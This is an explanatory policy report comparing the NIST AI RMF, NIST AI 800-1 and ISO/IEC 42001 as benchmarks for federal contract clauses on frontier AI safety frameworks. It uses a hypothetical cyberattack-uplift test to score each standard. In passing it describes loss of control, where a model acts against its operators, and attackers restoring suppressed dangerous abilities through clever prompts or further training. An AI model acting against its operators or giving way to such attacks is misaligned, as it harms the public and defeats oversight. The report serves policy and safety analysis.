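# NIST AI RMF, NIST AI 800-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for the safety frameworks of federal AI contractors

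## The three standards and the proposal to cite them in federal AI contracts

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, NIST AI 800-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 are documents on how organisations should manage the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and AI 800-1. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from two international standards bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). All three are voluntary unless a law or contract requires a company to follow them.

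The US government buys AI from the companies that build it, and it could refuse to buy from a company that has no written safety policy. Its contracts would then need some test of whether the policy is any good, and the quickest way to write that test is to cite an existing document. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and it makes the text of the cited document part of the contract.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

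A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of these companies publish a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which severe risks the company tests for, what results trigger action, and what action follows. These policies cover catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. This includes misuse risk, where people deliberately use a model to cause harm, for example to make a weapon or attack a power grid. It also includes loss of control, where a model acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop.

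The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a fair example. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or decisions. A model crosses the "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has safeguards that reduce the risk enough. For a model at the higher "Critical" threshold, it commits to having safeguards during development as well. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

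The company writes the thresholds, judges the results and can change the rules. If a contract clause merely required "a safety framework", the contractor could choose what goes in it, and a two-page statement of good intentions would satisfy the clause. If the clause required "an adequate safety framework", somebody would have to decide what adequate means, and the contracting officer who manages the purchase will rarely know much about testing models for weapons knowledge.

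Citing a standard takes that decision away from the officer. Every bidder must meet the same text, which people outside the government have already debated. If auditors already specialize in the standard, the government can also use them without having to train them. The drawback is that the clause can require no more than the cited text does. If the text does not mention capability thresholds, a contractor without any can still comply.

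### Guidance, requirements and regulation

How much a citation adds to a contract depends first on the type of document cited. Guidance is advice, so an organisation can adopt or adapt only parts of it and still truthfully say it used the guidance. A requirements standard lists what an organisation must do before it may claim to conform, and an auditor can check each item. A regulation, which a public authority makes under a statute, binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. A contract binds only the company that signs it, but the government can withhold payment or end the contract if the company breaks its terms.

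A document's verbs usually show whether it sets requirements or makes recommendations. Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A developer that *shall* test each model before release is in breach if it skips the test, whereas one that *should* test each model can skip the test, write down a reason, and argue that it has complied. Incorporating a recommendation into a contract does not by itself make it mandatory. The drafter can add a sentence that makes chosen recommendations mandatory, but they were not written to serve as requirements. NIST, for instance, intends organisations to put the AI RMF into operation "in varying degrees and capacities", which in a contract would let the contractor choose the degree.

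### The three documents and their status in December 2026

NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023, after Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. While developing it, NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is meant to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems to manage the risks and build systems that people can trust. NIST wrote it for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, and it is not specific to any use of AI. It is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. A companion document from July 2024, the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to systems that produce content such as text and images. It lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions.

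NIST is also revising the AI RMF, according to a notice that was on its website by August 2026. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions have little to do with catastrophic risk, so on their own they would not change how strict the framework is for a frontier developer, but NIST may make other changes too. If a contract cites "the NIST AI RMF" without a version number, the parties could dispute which text applies once the new version is out.

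AI 800-1 has a much narrower audience. Its full title is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that can be used for serious harm as well as for useful purposes. NIST's AI safety centre released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the contents as voluntary best practices for finding, measuring and reducing risks to public safety and national security, and names model developers as the main audience. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and the second added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. AI 800-1 is the only one of the three documents written chiefly for the companies that a frontier safety clause would cover. It is also the only one that never got past the draft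 stage in its best-known form, and companies cannot be certified against it.

Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", but NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) keeps the earlier statutory definition. NIST's centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (NSA, 2026). Its new documents have "SI" in their titles.

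The renaming makes it harder to tell what has become of AI 800-1. The public comment period on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and on 2 March 2026 NIST still listed it among its current drafts. The listing is weak evidence that work is continuing, because the list also includes the first draft, which the second replaced, and drafts on other subjects going back to 2019. It does suggest that NIST had neither finished the document nor formally withdrawn it by then.

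In November 2026, two drafts appeared in a new NIST series, Special Publication (SP) 2400. One, SP 2400-102, is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, presents it as building on the "historical" NIST AI 100-2 series, so AI 100-2 became SP 2400-102. By the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801, which is the number of the other draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" here means how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it, which a developer must measure, among other things, to judge misuse risk.

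Judging by its number, SP 2400-801 will probably replace AI 800-1 in the catalogue, but it may not cover the same material. A document on evaluating uplift could cover how to measure it but omit what a developer should do with the results, which is the more important part for a contract. SP 2400-801 is also unfinished, with comments open until 22 February 2027. For now, a drafter who wants to use AI 800-1 should cite it as the second public draft of January 2025 and should not assume that a final version will appear under that name.

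ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, in "shall" language, for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. A timeline in Schlenoff's keynote for an American National Standards Institute innovation summit dates the standard to December 2023. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems can apply it, from a hospital that buys a scheduling tool to a frontier developer. Like the NIST documents, it has no legal force of its own. It is copyrighted and sold, while the NIST documents are not, so a member of the public who wants to know what a contract citing it requires has to buy a copy.

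ISO/IEC 42001 is also the only one of the three that an organisation can be certified against. ISO does not issue the certificates itself. A certification body, usually a private audit company, examines the organisation and issues the certificate, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. The organisation draws up a Statement of Applicability, which lists the standard's controls that it applies or excludes and gives its reasons. In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, on the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems.

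Schlenoff's timeline, which runs to February 2026, shows no later edition of ISO/IEC 42001, though a single slide probably wouldn't show a small amendment. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so this one is due for its first review by 2028, and an amendment can come sooner. A drafter should cite the standard with its year, as "ISO/IEC 42001:2023", and check ISO's catalogue for amendments on the day the contract goes out.

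### Who proposed using procurement

Calls to back AI risk standards with federal purchasing power began within months of the AI RMF's publication. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) cites two examples from 2023. In July, three members of Congress sent a letter about the framework to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies. In September, Brad Smith of Microsoft testified before the Senate. Schoemaker, a US Air Force major, then developed the idea at length for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

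The argument for the proposal starts from the government's buying power. The government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, and companies that change their practices to win federal work often extend the changes to their other customers. Cybersecurity is the precedent. A 2002 statute required NIST to write security standards for federal information systems, and procurement rules later obliged suppliers to follow them. By Schoemaker's account, this made NIST's cybersecurity framework close to a world standard. The precedent is weaker for AI, because only $3.3 billion of federal awards went to AI in 2022, less than half a per cent of the total. A frontier developer with a large commercial business could perhaps give up federal contracts rather than follow the rules, which a defence contractor can't do.

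Schoemaker did not think the AI RMF was ready to be cited in federal AI contracts, because it is voluntary and sets no levels of risk. NIST would have to revise it, or write a new document with mandatory requirements and a way to assess them. A revision is under way, but the changes that the AI Action Plan ordered are deletions and include none of the mandatory text Schoemaker wanted.

Much of the CSET report is about how to check compliance, using the Department of Defense's cybersecurity rules as an example. The department at first let suppliers attest to their own compliance. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found them missing many of the required controls, including basic ones. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70 per cent claimed to comply based on a self-assessment, but only 13 per cent met the minimum. When the department proposed outside audits for nearly everyone, suppliers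 objected to the burden, and it cut the number that would need one from about 221,000 to about 78,000. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private auditors would in effect be making the government's decision about who could bid. Schoemaker therefore recommends the arrangement used for cloud services, where a private auditor examines the supplier and reports, and a government office decides.

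One assumption behind that recommendation does not apply to frontier safety frameworks. Schoemaker expected outside audits of AI to be manageable because the auditor would examine a single product rather than a whole company's practices. But a frontier safety framework is a company-wide practice that governs which models the developer tests, when it tests them and who may stop a release, often long before an agency has a product to buy.

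The rules that Schoemaker built on are no longer in force. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, and OMB replaced its guidance to agencies that April. The Trump administration dislikes AI regulation, but it still uses contract terms to shape how companies build their models. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to add terms to their contracts for large language models requiring truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government, has since drafted its own AI clause. The July 2025 order covers what models say to their users and does not address catastrophic risk.

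Anyone drafting or judging a clause on safety frameworks needs to know whether the cited standard is specific enough that a weak framework would fail it, and whether the government can accept a contractor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of reviewing the framework itself.

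## How to test whether a standard is specific enough

A reader can test whether a weak frontier safety framework would breach a standard by imagining a developer that has a worrying test result but wants to make a sale, then checking what the standard would require it to do.

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer gives moderately skilled people a simulated cyberattack task shortly before releasing a model. They complete it 45 per cent of the time with the model's help and 20 per cent without it. The developer wants to sell the model to a federal agency in 30 days. The model more than doubles the success rate, but the figures alone don't show whether that is too much. The developer has no duty to slow down unless some rule connects the result to an action.

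### Seven questions and three scores

The table breaks such a rule into seven questions, each with a short name, and shows what each one decides in the invented case.

| Name | Question | What it decides in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Which severe harms must the developer assess? | Whether it had to test for cyberattacks at all |
| Trigger | What level of capability or risk triggers a duty? | Whether 45 per cent against 20 is enough to matter |
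| Measurement | How must the developer measure that level? | Who takes part, how long they get and which tools the model can use |
| Response | What must the developer do, or stop doing, when a model reaches the trigger? | Whether the sale can go ahead on day 30 |
| Safeguards | What safeguards and security must it have, and what evidence must show that they work? | Whether a filter on hacking requests is enough, and who has tried to get past it |
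| Timing | When must it do all this (before training, internal use or release), and how often again? | Whether the test should have come before the developer's own staff used the model |
| Checking | What record or outside check would let a reviewer mark a failure? | Whether the agency ever learns about the 45 per cent |

Each document gets one of three scores on each question. It scores "requires" if mandatory wording obliges the developer to give an answer a reviewer could check, "suggests" if it recommends an answer or offers one as an example, and "silent" if it has nothing on the point. The difference between "suggests" and "silent" matters because a drafter can make a suggestion mandatory but has to write missing text from scratch.

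A document can score "requires" without stating the number itself. On the trigger question, "The developer shall set a measurable limit on cyberattack capability before training" would score "requires", even though the developer picks the limit. "The developer shall set criteria for its risks" would score "suggests" at most, because a developer could comply by setting criteria for billing errors and never consider cyberattacks.

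Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one gap can make the other requirements ineffective. If a standard required measurement and records but no response to the results, the hypothetical developer could measure the 45 per cent, record it and ship the model on day 30 without breaching the standard.

### Where the questions come from

Most of the questions follow from a method that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity over some period. Because it can't observe the risk directly from day to day, it translates the tolerance into thresholds on two kinds of measurable indicator. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks.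 A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as how often attackers get past them. The thresholds are paired, so that if the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. If they can't, the developer must pause development until they do.

In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain a stated level of security to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 per cent. They concede that linking a test score to a probability of damage is still hard. One method they propose is to ask experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. The invented developer has no such estimate,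 so it knows only that its model adds 25 points in a simulation.

The timing and checking questions also come from Campos and colleagues, who argue that developers should do most of their risk management before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and the pressure to compromise grows as a release date approaches. A developer that first thinks about its threshold 30 days before a sale faces both problems. They also want developers to repeat the tests during training and after release, since better tools can make an existing model more dangerous. They recommend that outside parties vet the test methods and run their own tests, and that the developer keep a register listing, for each risk, who is responsible, which thresholds apply and how well the safeguards are working.

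Companies' published frameworks answer few of these questions firmly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from Campos and colleagues. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall is in commitments that at least one competitor already makes. The scoring also sets a precedent for separating "requires" from "suggests", because "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

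One of their examples shows how omitting a trigger can hide the fact that a model would have met it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that these frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds and that there are no standardised external audits of them. The agreement between the other sources is weaker evidence than it appears, because SaferAI, a research organisation, produced both the criteria and the scores, and helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it scored. The better reason to accept the seven questions is that a developer could exploit the absence of any one of them, as the invented case shows.

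### The Oxford-led comparison of frameworks and standards

Standards bodies worked on risk for decades before any AI company wrote a frontier safety framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025), by a group led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares existing risk standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, which were chosen because they were among the longest established. The main standards in the comparison are ISO 31000, on risk management in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. The paper also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, on how to deal with safety when writing standards, and ISO 14971, on medical devices.

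The frameworks did better than the standards on harms and response. They name the dangers a developer must look for, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas the standards describe a procedure for finding risks and leave the list open. The frameworks also tie thresholds to decisions. Meta's thresholds lead to "stop development", "do not release" or "release", and each of Anthropic's requires a set of deployment and security measures. Some frameworks use a quick test to decide whether a model needs a deeper one. Several provide for incident reports or testing by outsiders, and they list safeguards made for AI, such as misuse filters and staged release. Ziosi and colleagues found little of this in the standards, whose drafters had single-application systems in mind.

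The frameworks mostly did not explain why they set their thresholds where they did. Anthropic was one of the most explicit about where its levels came from, and said it had modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The frameworks' thresholds tend to describe a frightening scenario without giving its likelihood or severity, so nobody can tell whether the top level for cyberattacks represents as much risk as the top level for biological weapons. Aviation, by comparison, allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The frameworks also seldom explained how to turn a test score into an estimate of harm, or how to combine the results of different methods.

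The standards are strong on these points. They call for an organisation to define likelihood and consequences, examine whether its existing controls work, and record and justify its decisions. Guide 51 also calls for evaluating the risk both before and after applying safeguards, which few of the frameworks do.

A developer that followed only ISO 31000 would therefore have to consider what a result of 45 per cent means in likelihood and severity, if it had that result. But it might never have run the test, because the standard contains no instruction to look at cyberattacks. A developer with a typical frontier framework would probably have run the test and might have stopped the sale, but it could not have explained why it set its threshold at 40 per cent rather than 50.

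Ziosi and colleagues excluded ISO/IEC 42001 because managing risk is only one component of a management system, so their finding that risk standards are too abstract for frontier AI doesn't automatically apply to it. They also compared documents rather than conduct, and they acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they publish. They sensibly recommend that future standards combine the strengths of existing risk standards and companies' published documents, but that doesn't help a drafter who has to cite something now.

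### Questions that researchers have not settled

For some of the seven questions, no standard could give an answer that experts would agree on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) catalogues unresolved problems and sorts them into three types: those where researchers lack a scientific consensus, those where frontier AI doesn't fit established risk management methods, and those where people broadly agree on what should happen but it isn't happening.

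The answer to the trigger question can depend on the baseline. Many developers measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some alternative, but they disagree about which alternative to use. If people using a competitor's model already complete the simulated attack 42 per cent of the time, the invented developer's model adds 25 percentage points compared with no AI but only 3 compared with the competitor's model. If every company compares its model with the latest release, the total risk can keep rising even though no single model adds much.

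How to measure a model's capabilities is also unsettled. A test can understate what a model can do if the testers allow it less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than real users will have. Small changes to the prompt can also shift the result. Even a careful test may not predict real attacks, where the targets defend themselves and the goals are less clearly defined. The invented 45 per cent could therefore understate what the model can do and still be a poor guide to how much damage it would cause.

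It is still unclear whether safeguards last. Developers can train a model to suppress a dangerous ability, but attackers can often bring it back with clever prompts or further training. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Some developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Safety cases can't rule out risks nobody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether they suit a technology that changes this fast.

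Researchers have not agreed how much access outside assessors need, although those who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. The problem with assessors' independence is mainly one of practice. In many supposedly external audits, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and in some the developer could block publication of the results.

A drafter can use this sorting to decide which requirements to make specific. Scientists still disagree about how to measure a model's help with cyberattacks, so fixing one protocol in a standard would mean taking a side. Giving assessors the right to publish, or requiring a written decision before staff use a new model internally, would only enforce what most experts already recommend. The catalogue is less useful on records and security, which it excludes to keep the work manageable, and it offers no solutions, by design.

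### Flexible principles or specific rules

The main argument against requiring specific standards is that the science is unsettled. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as an order to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, with broad principles, such as a requirement that models be safe and secure. Rules are cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking, since a developer told to run one named test may run it and look no further. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

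Anthropic's experience suggests that fixed thresholds become outdated. Its 2023 policy promised specific safeguards at specific levels of capability. When Anthropic (2026) replaced it with version 3.0 in February, it said the levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The new policy replaces some hard commitments with public goals that the company grades itself against, and adds a published risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, and a standard reviewed every five years can't keep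 up with changes at that pace.

A company has an interest in loosening its own promises, but some outsiders accepted the reasoning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, the research centre where Schuett works, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

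These are good arguments about regulation, but they are weaker for a contract, which needs requirements a supplier can fail. Schuett and colleagues pair their principles with overseers who can judge whether a developer's practices are adequate, which a contracting officer with 30 days to close a purchase can't do. If the contract requires only that the developer manage its risks appropriately, the invented developer can write a paragraph concluding that 45 per cent is acceptable, and the agency will struggle to show a breach. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable where their assumptions don't hold.

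A duty can also be specific without relying on numbers or named tests, which go out of date fastest. A much longer-lasting duty would require a developer to set a measurable limit in advance, give reasons for it, tell the agency when a model reaches it, and hold the sale until the safeguards have passed an outside test. Anthropic's own account gives some support for hard duties of this kind, because it credits the company's old policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. A standard could require any developer in doubt to treat the threshold as reached. The invented developer would then know what to do on day one, even if experts were still arguing about its 25 points on day 30.

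The box-ticking objection is harder to answer, because a developer that sets its own limit could set it at 90 per cent and satisfy all seven questions. Stelling and colleagues admit the same weakness in their scoring, where a company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. A low score on the seven questions is good evidence that a standard is too vague to rely on, but a high score doesn't show that any particular framework is sound. Somebody who understands the tests still has to judge whether the limit is reasonable.

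## Testing the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The AI RMF leaves the choice of limits to the organisation using it. Part 1 discusses how to think about risk and what makes an AI system trustworthy. Part 2, the Core, lists the results an organisation following the framework would achieve. A contracting officer checking whether a contractor was "aligned with the AI RMF" would have to start with the Core.

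### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions, each with categories and subcategories.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles, training and responsibility across the whole organisation | 6 | 19 |
| Map | What a system is for, whom it could affect and how | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Testing and tracking the risks found under Map | 4 | 22 |
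| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks, and doing it | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

Most subcategories describe an outcome as already achieved, in a sentence or two, without using "shall" or "should". Under Govern 2.3, for example, the organisation's executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI. An auditor could check whether each outcome has been achieved, which makes the subcategories easier to use in a contract than ordinary advice.

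NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and accepts that some organisations will select only some of the categories and subcategories. A contractor that applied 20 of the 72 subcategories would be using the framework as NIST intended. A contract clause requiring "alignment with the AI RMF" therefore does not specify which subcategories the contractor has to meet.

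The Playbook, an online companion, suggests steps for achieving the framework's outcomes. It is also voluntary, and users can choose the suggestions that suit them. NIST plans to update it frequently and reviews comments on it twice a year, so the text cited in a contract could change faster than the framework itself.

### What NIST wrote about severe risk

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance", on the grounds that the acceptable level depends on the application and changes over time. Where no law or sector guideline sets a level, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance". NIST doesn't define "reasonable", and its roadmap for the framework lists guidance on the subject as future work. NIST also concedes that, while such questions remain unresolved, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily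 applicable" in some contexts. Frontier AI may well be one of them, since developers' own frameworks also define risk tolerance poorly.

The document's strictest sentence, a page later, applies when a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present". In that case, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks well enough. Read literally, this is stricter than OpenAI's policy, which lets the company keep developing a model at the "High" threshold.

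A contractor could get around the sentence in several ways. NIST doesn't define "catastrophic" or "present". The other examples in the sentence are impacts that are "imminent" and harms that are "actually occurring", so a contractor could argue that a merely possible risk isn't present yet. The developer also judges when it can manage the risks well enough to resume. The sentence is in Part 1, in a discussion of how to set priorities, so a contractor that compared its policy only with the 72 subcategories would miss it.

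Under Manage 1.1 of the Core, someone determines whether the system meets its objectives and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". NIST doesn't say which findings should lead to a "no". Many other subcategories call for documentation, but this one doesn't, so an email approving the system would satisfy it.

Measure 2.6 comes closest to connecting a test result to a limit. Before deployment, the organisation shows that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". This would be a usable condition for release if the tolerance were fixed, but each organisation writes its own under Map 1.5.

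Measure 2.6 also suits accidents better than misuse. The safety metrics NIST lists there include reliability, robustness and response times when a system fails, but the model in the running case, which helps people carry out cyberattacks, is dangerous because it works well. The developer evaluates the safety risks it identified under Map, so if it never identified cyberattacks, it has no reason to test for them. NIST's introduction to Map mentions anticipating risks from uses "beyond intended use", but none of the subcategories mentions weapons or cyberattacks.

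### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, adds some of the dangers missing from the Core. Its 12 risks include false statements, privacy leaks and copyright infringement. They also include easier access to information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and information security risks such as lower barriers to hacking and malware.

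The profile's 12 risks do not include loss of control. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was evidence in 2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. The passage on CBRN weapons is also out of date. It cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers, but by early 2026 Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low.

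The profile's suggested actions, more than 200 in all, are more concrete than the Core. Each has a code for its subcategory and tags for the risks it addresses. For example, GV-1.3-003 is the third action under Govern 1.3, which covers matching the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. In it, NIST suggests that a developer establish "a test plan and response policy, before developing highly capable models", to evaluate the models periodically for CBRN misuse and offensive cyber capabilities.

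An agency could ask for evidence that the developer had done this. To address the risk that a model makes cyberattacks easier, GV-1.3-003 calls for a test plan and a response policy, both of which should be written before the model is developed. Because the evaluation is periodic, there should be more than one set of results. Other suggested actions would produce further records. Under GV-1.5-003, the developer keeps a history of its tests, and under MS-2.3-003, it shares pre-deployment test results with people such as those who approve releases. If the developer in the running case had no plan until it ran its trial shortly before release, the dates alone would show that it had not followed GV-1.3-003.

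The dates would show less about whether the plan was any good. NIST doesn't define "highly capable", and a response policy that consisted of telling the sales team would still be a response policy. Two neighbouring actions have similar weaknesses:

- GV-1.3-002 suggests "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" as part of deciding whether to deploy. A minimum makes sense for accuracy, but a dangerous ability needs a maximum. NIST also tagged this action for CBRN risk and not for information security, so a developer could say that it doesn't apply to cyberattacks.
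- GV-1.3-007 suggests devising "a plan to halt" the development or deployment of a system with unacceptable risk. A developer can write the plan and never use it.

GV-1.3-006 reuses the list of conditions from the strict sentence in the AI RMF, except that catastrophic risks that "are present" become large-scale risks that "could occur". This removes the argument over whether a possible harm counts. But the profile recommends that the organisation re-evaluate its risk tolerance, whereas the 2023 text recommends that it stop.

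### One test result, two opposite decisions

Suppose the developer in the running case wants to make the sale. Under Map, it describes the model as a coding assistant for government staff and rates cyber misuse as unlikely because the agency vets its users. Its written tolerance rules out any model if moderately skilled people using it complete the simulated attack more than half the time. They succeed 45 per cent of the time with this model, so it is within the tolerance, as Measure 2.6 requires. The developer documents the remaining risk under Manage 1.4 and chooses to accept it under Manage 1.3, where NIST's other listed options are mitigating, transferring and avoiding the risk. It then determines under Manage 1.1 that deployment should proceed, and delivers the model on day 30.

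A more cautious developer with the same result might have a risk tolerance that excludes any model doubling people's success rate. An increase from 20 to 45 per cent exceeds that limit, so the developer would determine under Manage 1.1 that deployment should not proceed. It could also quote NIST's sentence about ceasing development. Both developers can truthfully tell the agency that they followed the AI RMF.

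The first developer could even have chosen its limit after seeing the result. NIST expects most users to start with Map, but once an organisation has its governance in place, it can perform the functions "in any order". A developer that measured 45 per cent could set a limit of 50 per cent the next day, and the agency would struggle to name a subcategory that the developer had breached. The agency could argue that 50 per cent isn't a reasonable tolerance, or that a gain of 25 points means a catastrophic risk is present. But NIST leaves "precise threshold values" to human judgment, and the contractor's engineers will know more about the test than the contracting officer.

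The AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile both score "suggests" on all seven questions. Each contains something relevant to every question, but neither has the mandatory wording needed for "requires".

| Question | Closest text in the AI RMF | What the Generative AI Profile adds |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Top priority for risks of serious injury or death | CBRN weapons and offensive cyber capabilities |
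| Trigger | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Approval thresholds that reflect measured capabilities and risks |
| Measurement | Documented tests in conditions similar to deployment | Trying out new methods of measuring CBRN and cyber risks |
| Response | Ceasing development where catastrophic risks are present; a decision on whether to proceed | A plan to halt |
| Safeguards | Regular checks that controls work; a security evaluation | Internal and external evaluation of how robust the safety measures are |
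| Timing | Tests before deployment and regularly in operation | A test plan before developing highly capable models |
| Checking | Written records; assessors from inside or outside the company | Independent evaluation in proportion to the risk |

The measurement row has little detail on trials like the one in the running case. Measure 2.2 helps somewhat, because it states that people who take part in evaluations should be "representative of the relevant population", which here would mean people like the attackers the developer is worried about. It doesn't cover how long participants should get or which tools the model may use. NIST addresses uplift evaluation in a separate draft of November 2026, so a contract that cites only the AI RMF won't include that detail.

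A company with only a two-page statement of good intentions would fail a contract clause that required all 72 of the framework's subcategories, because it would have no inventory of its AI systems, no monitoring plan and no way of assigning responsibility for switching a system off. But a company could make a reckless decision and still pass if it documented the decision well.

### Why NIST kept the framework general

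NIST wrote the AI RMF for many kinds of organisations, not as a test for frontier developers. It developed the framework by consensus over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework had to work even for a bank scoring loans, which does not need a threshold on weapons knowledge, so a single risk tolerance would have been wrong for most users.

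NIST expected the detail to come from separate documents called profiles, which apply the Core to particular settings. In its roadmap, NIST encourages organisations to write their own profiles, alone or together, and gives large language models and acquisition as examples of possible subjects. On this view, critics who fault the framework itself for having no capability thresholds overlook the profiles, which were supposed to contain them.

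The framework's lack of a set risk tolerance can even help a contract drafter. NIST expects organisations to follow existing rules on tolerance where there are any, and notes that policymakers can influence the level, so a contract could set it. For example, the contract could bar any model that raises participants' success rate in a specified cyberattack trial by more than ten percentage points, unless outside testers have tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. Measure 2.6 would then include a specific limit, and a model that raised the success rate by 25 points would fail until its safeguards passed the outside test.

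This is a good defence of the AI RMF as guidance, but a weaker argument for citing it in a contract, because the drafter in that example still had to choose the harm, the trial, the limit and the response. The citation adds only the records and roles around them, which have some value, particularly if contractors already have them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline, so most bidders would probably be familiar with a clause that uses its vocabulary.

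### Profiles from outside NIST

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started work on the missing detail before NIST had finished the framework. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed guidance on catastrophic risks to go with the AI RMF. Its last revision was in February 2023, a month after version 1.0 of the framework came out. Barrett and others at Berkeley then wrote a full profile for general-purpose AI and foundation models, first published in November 2023.

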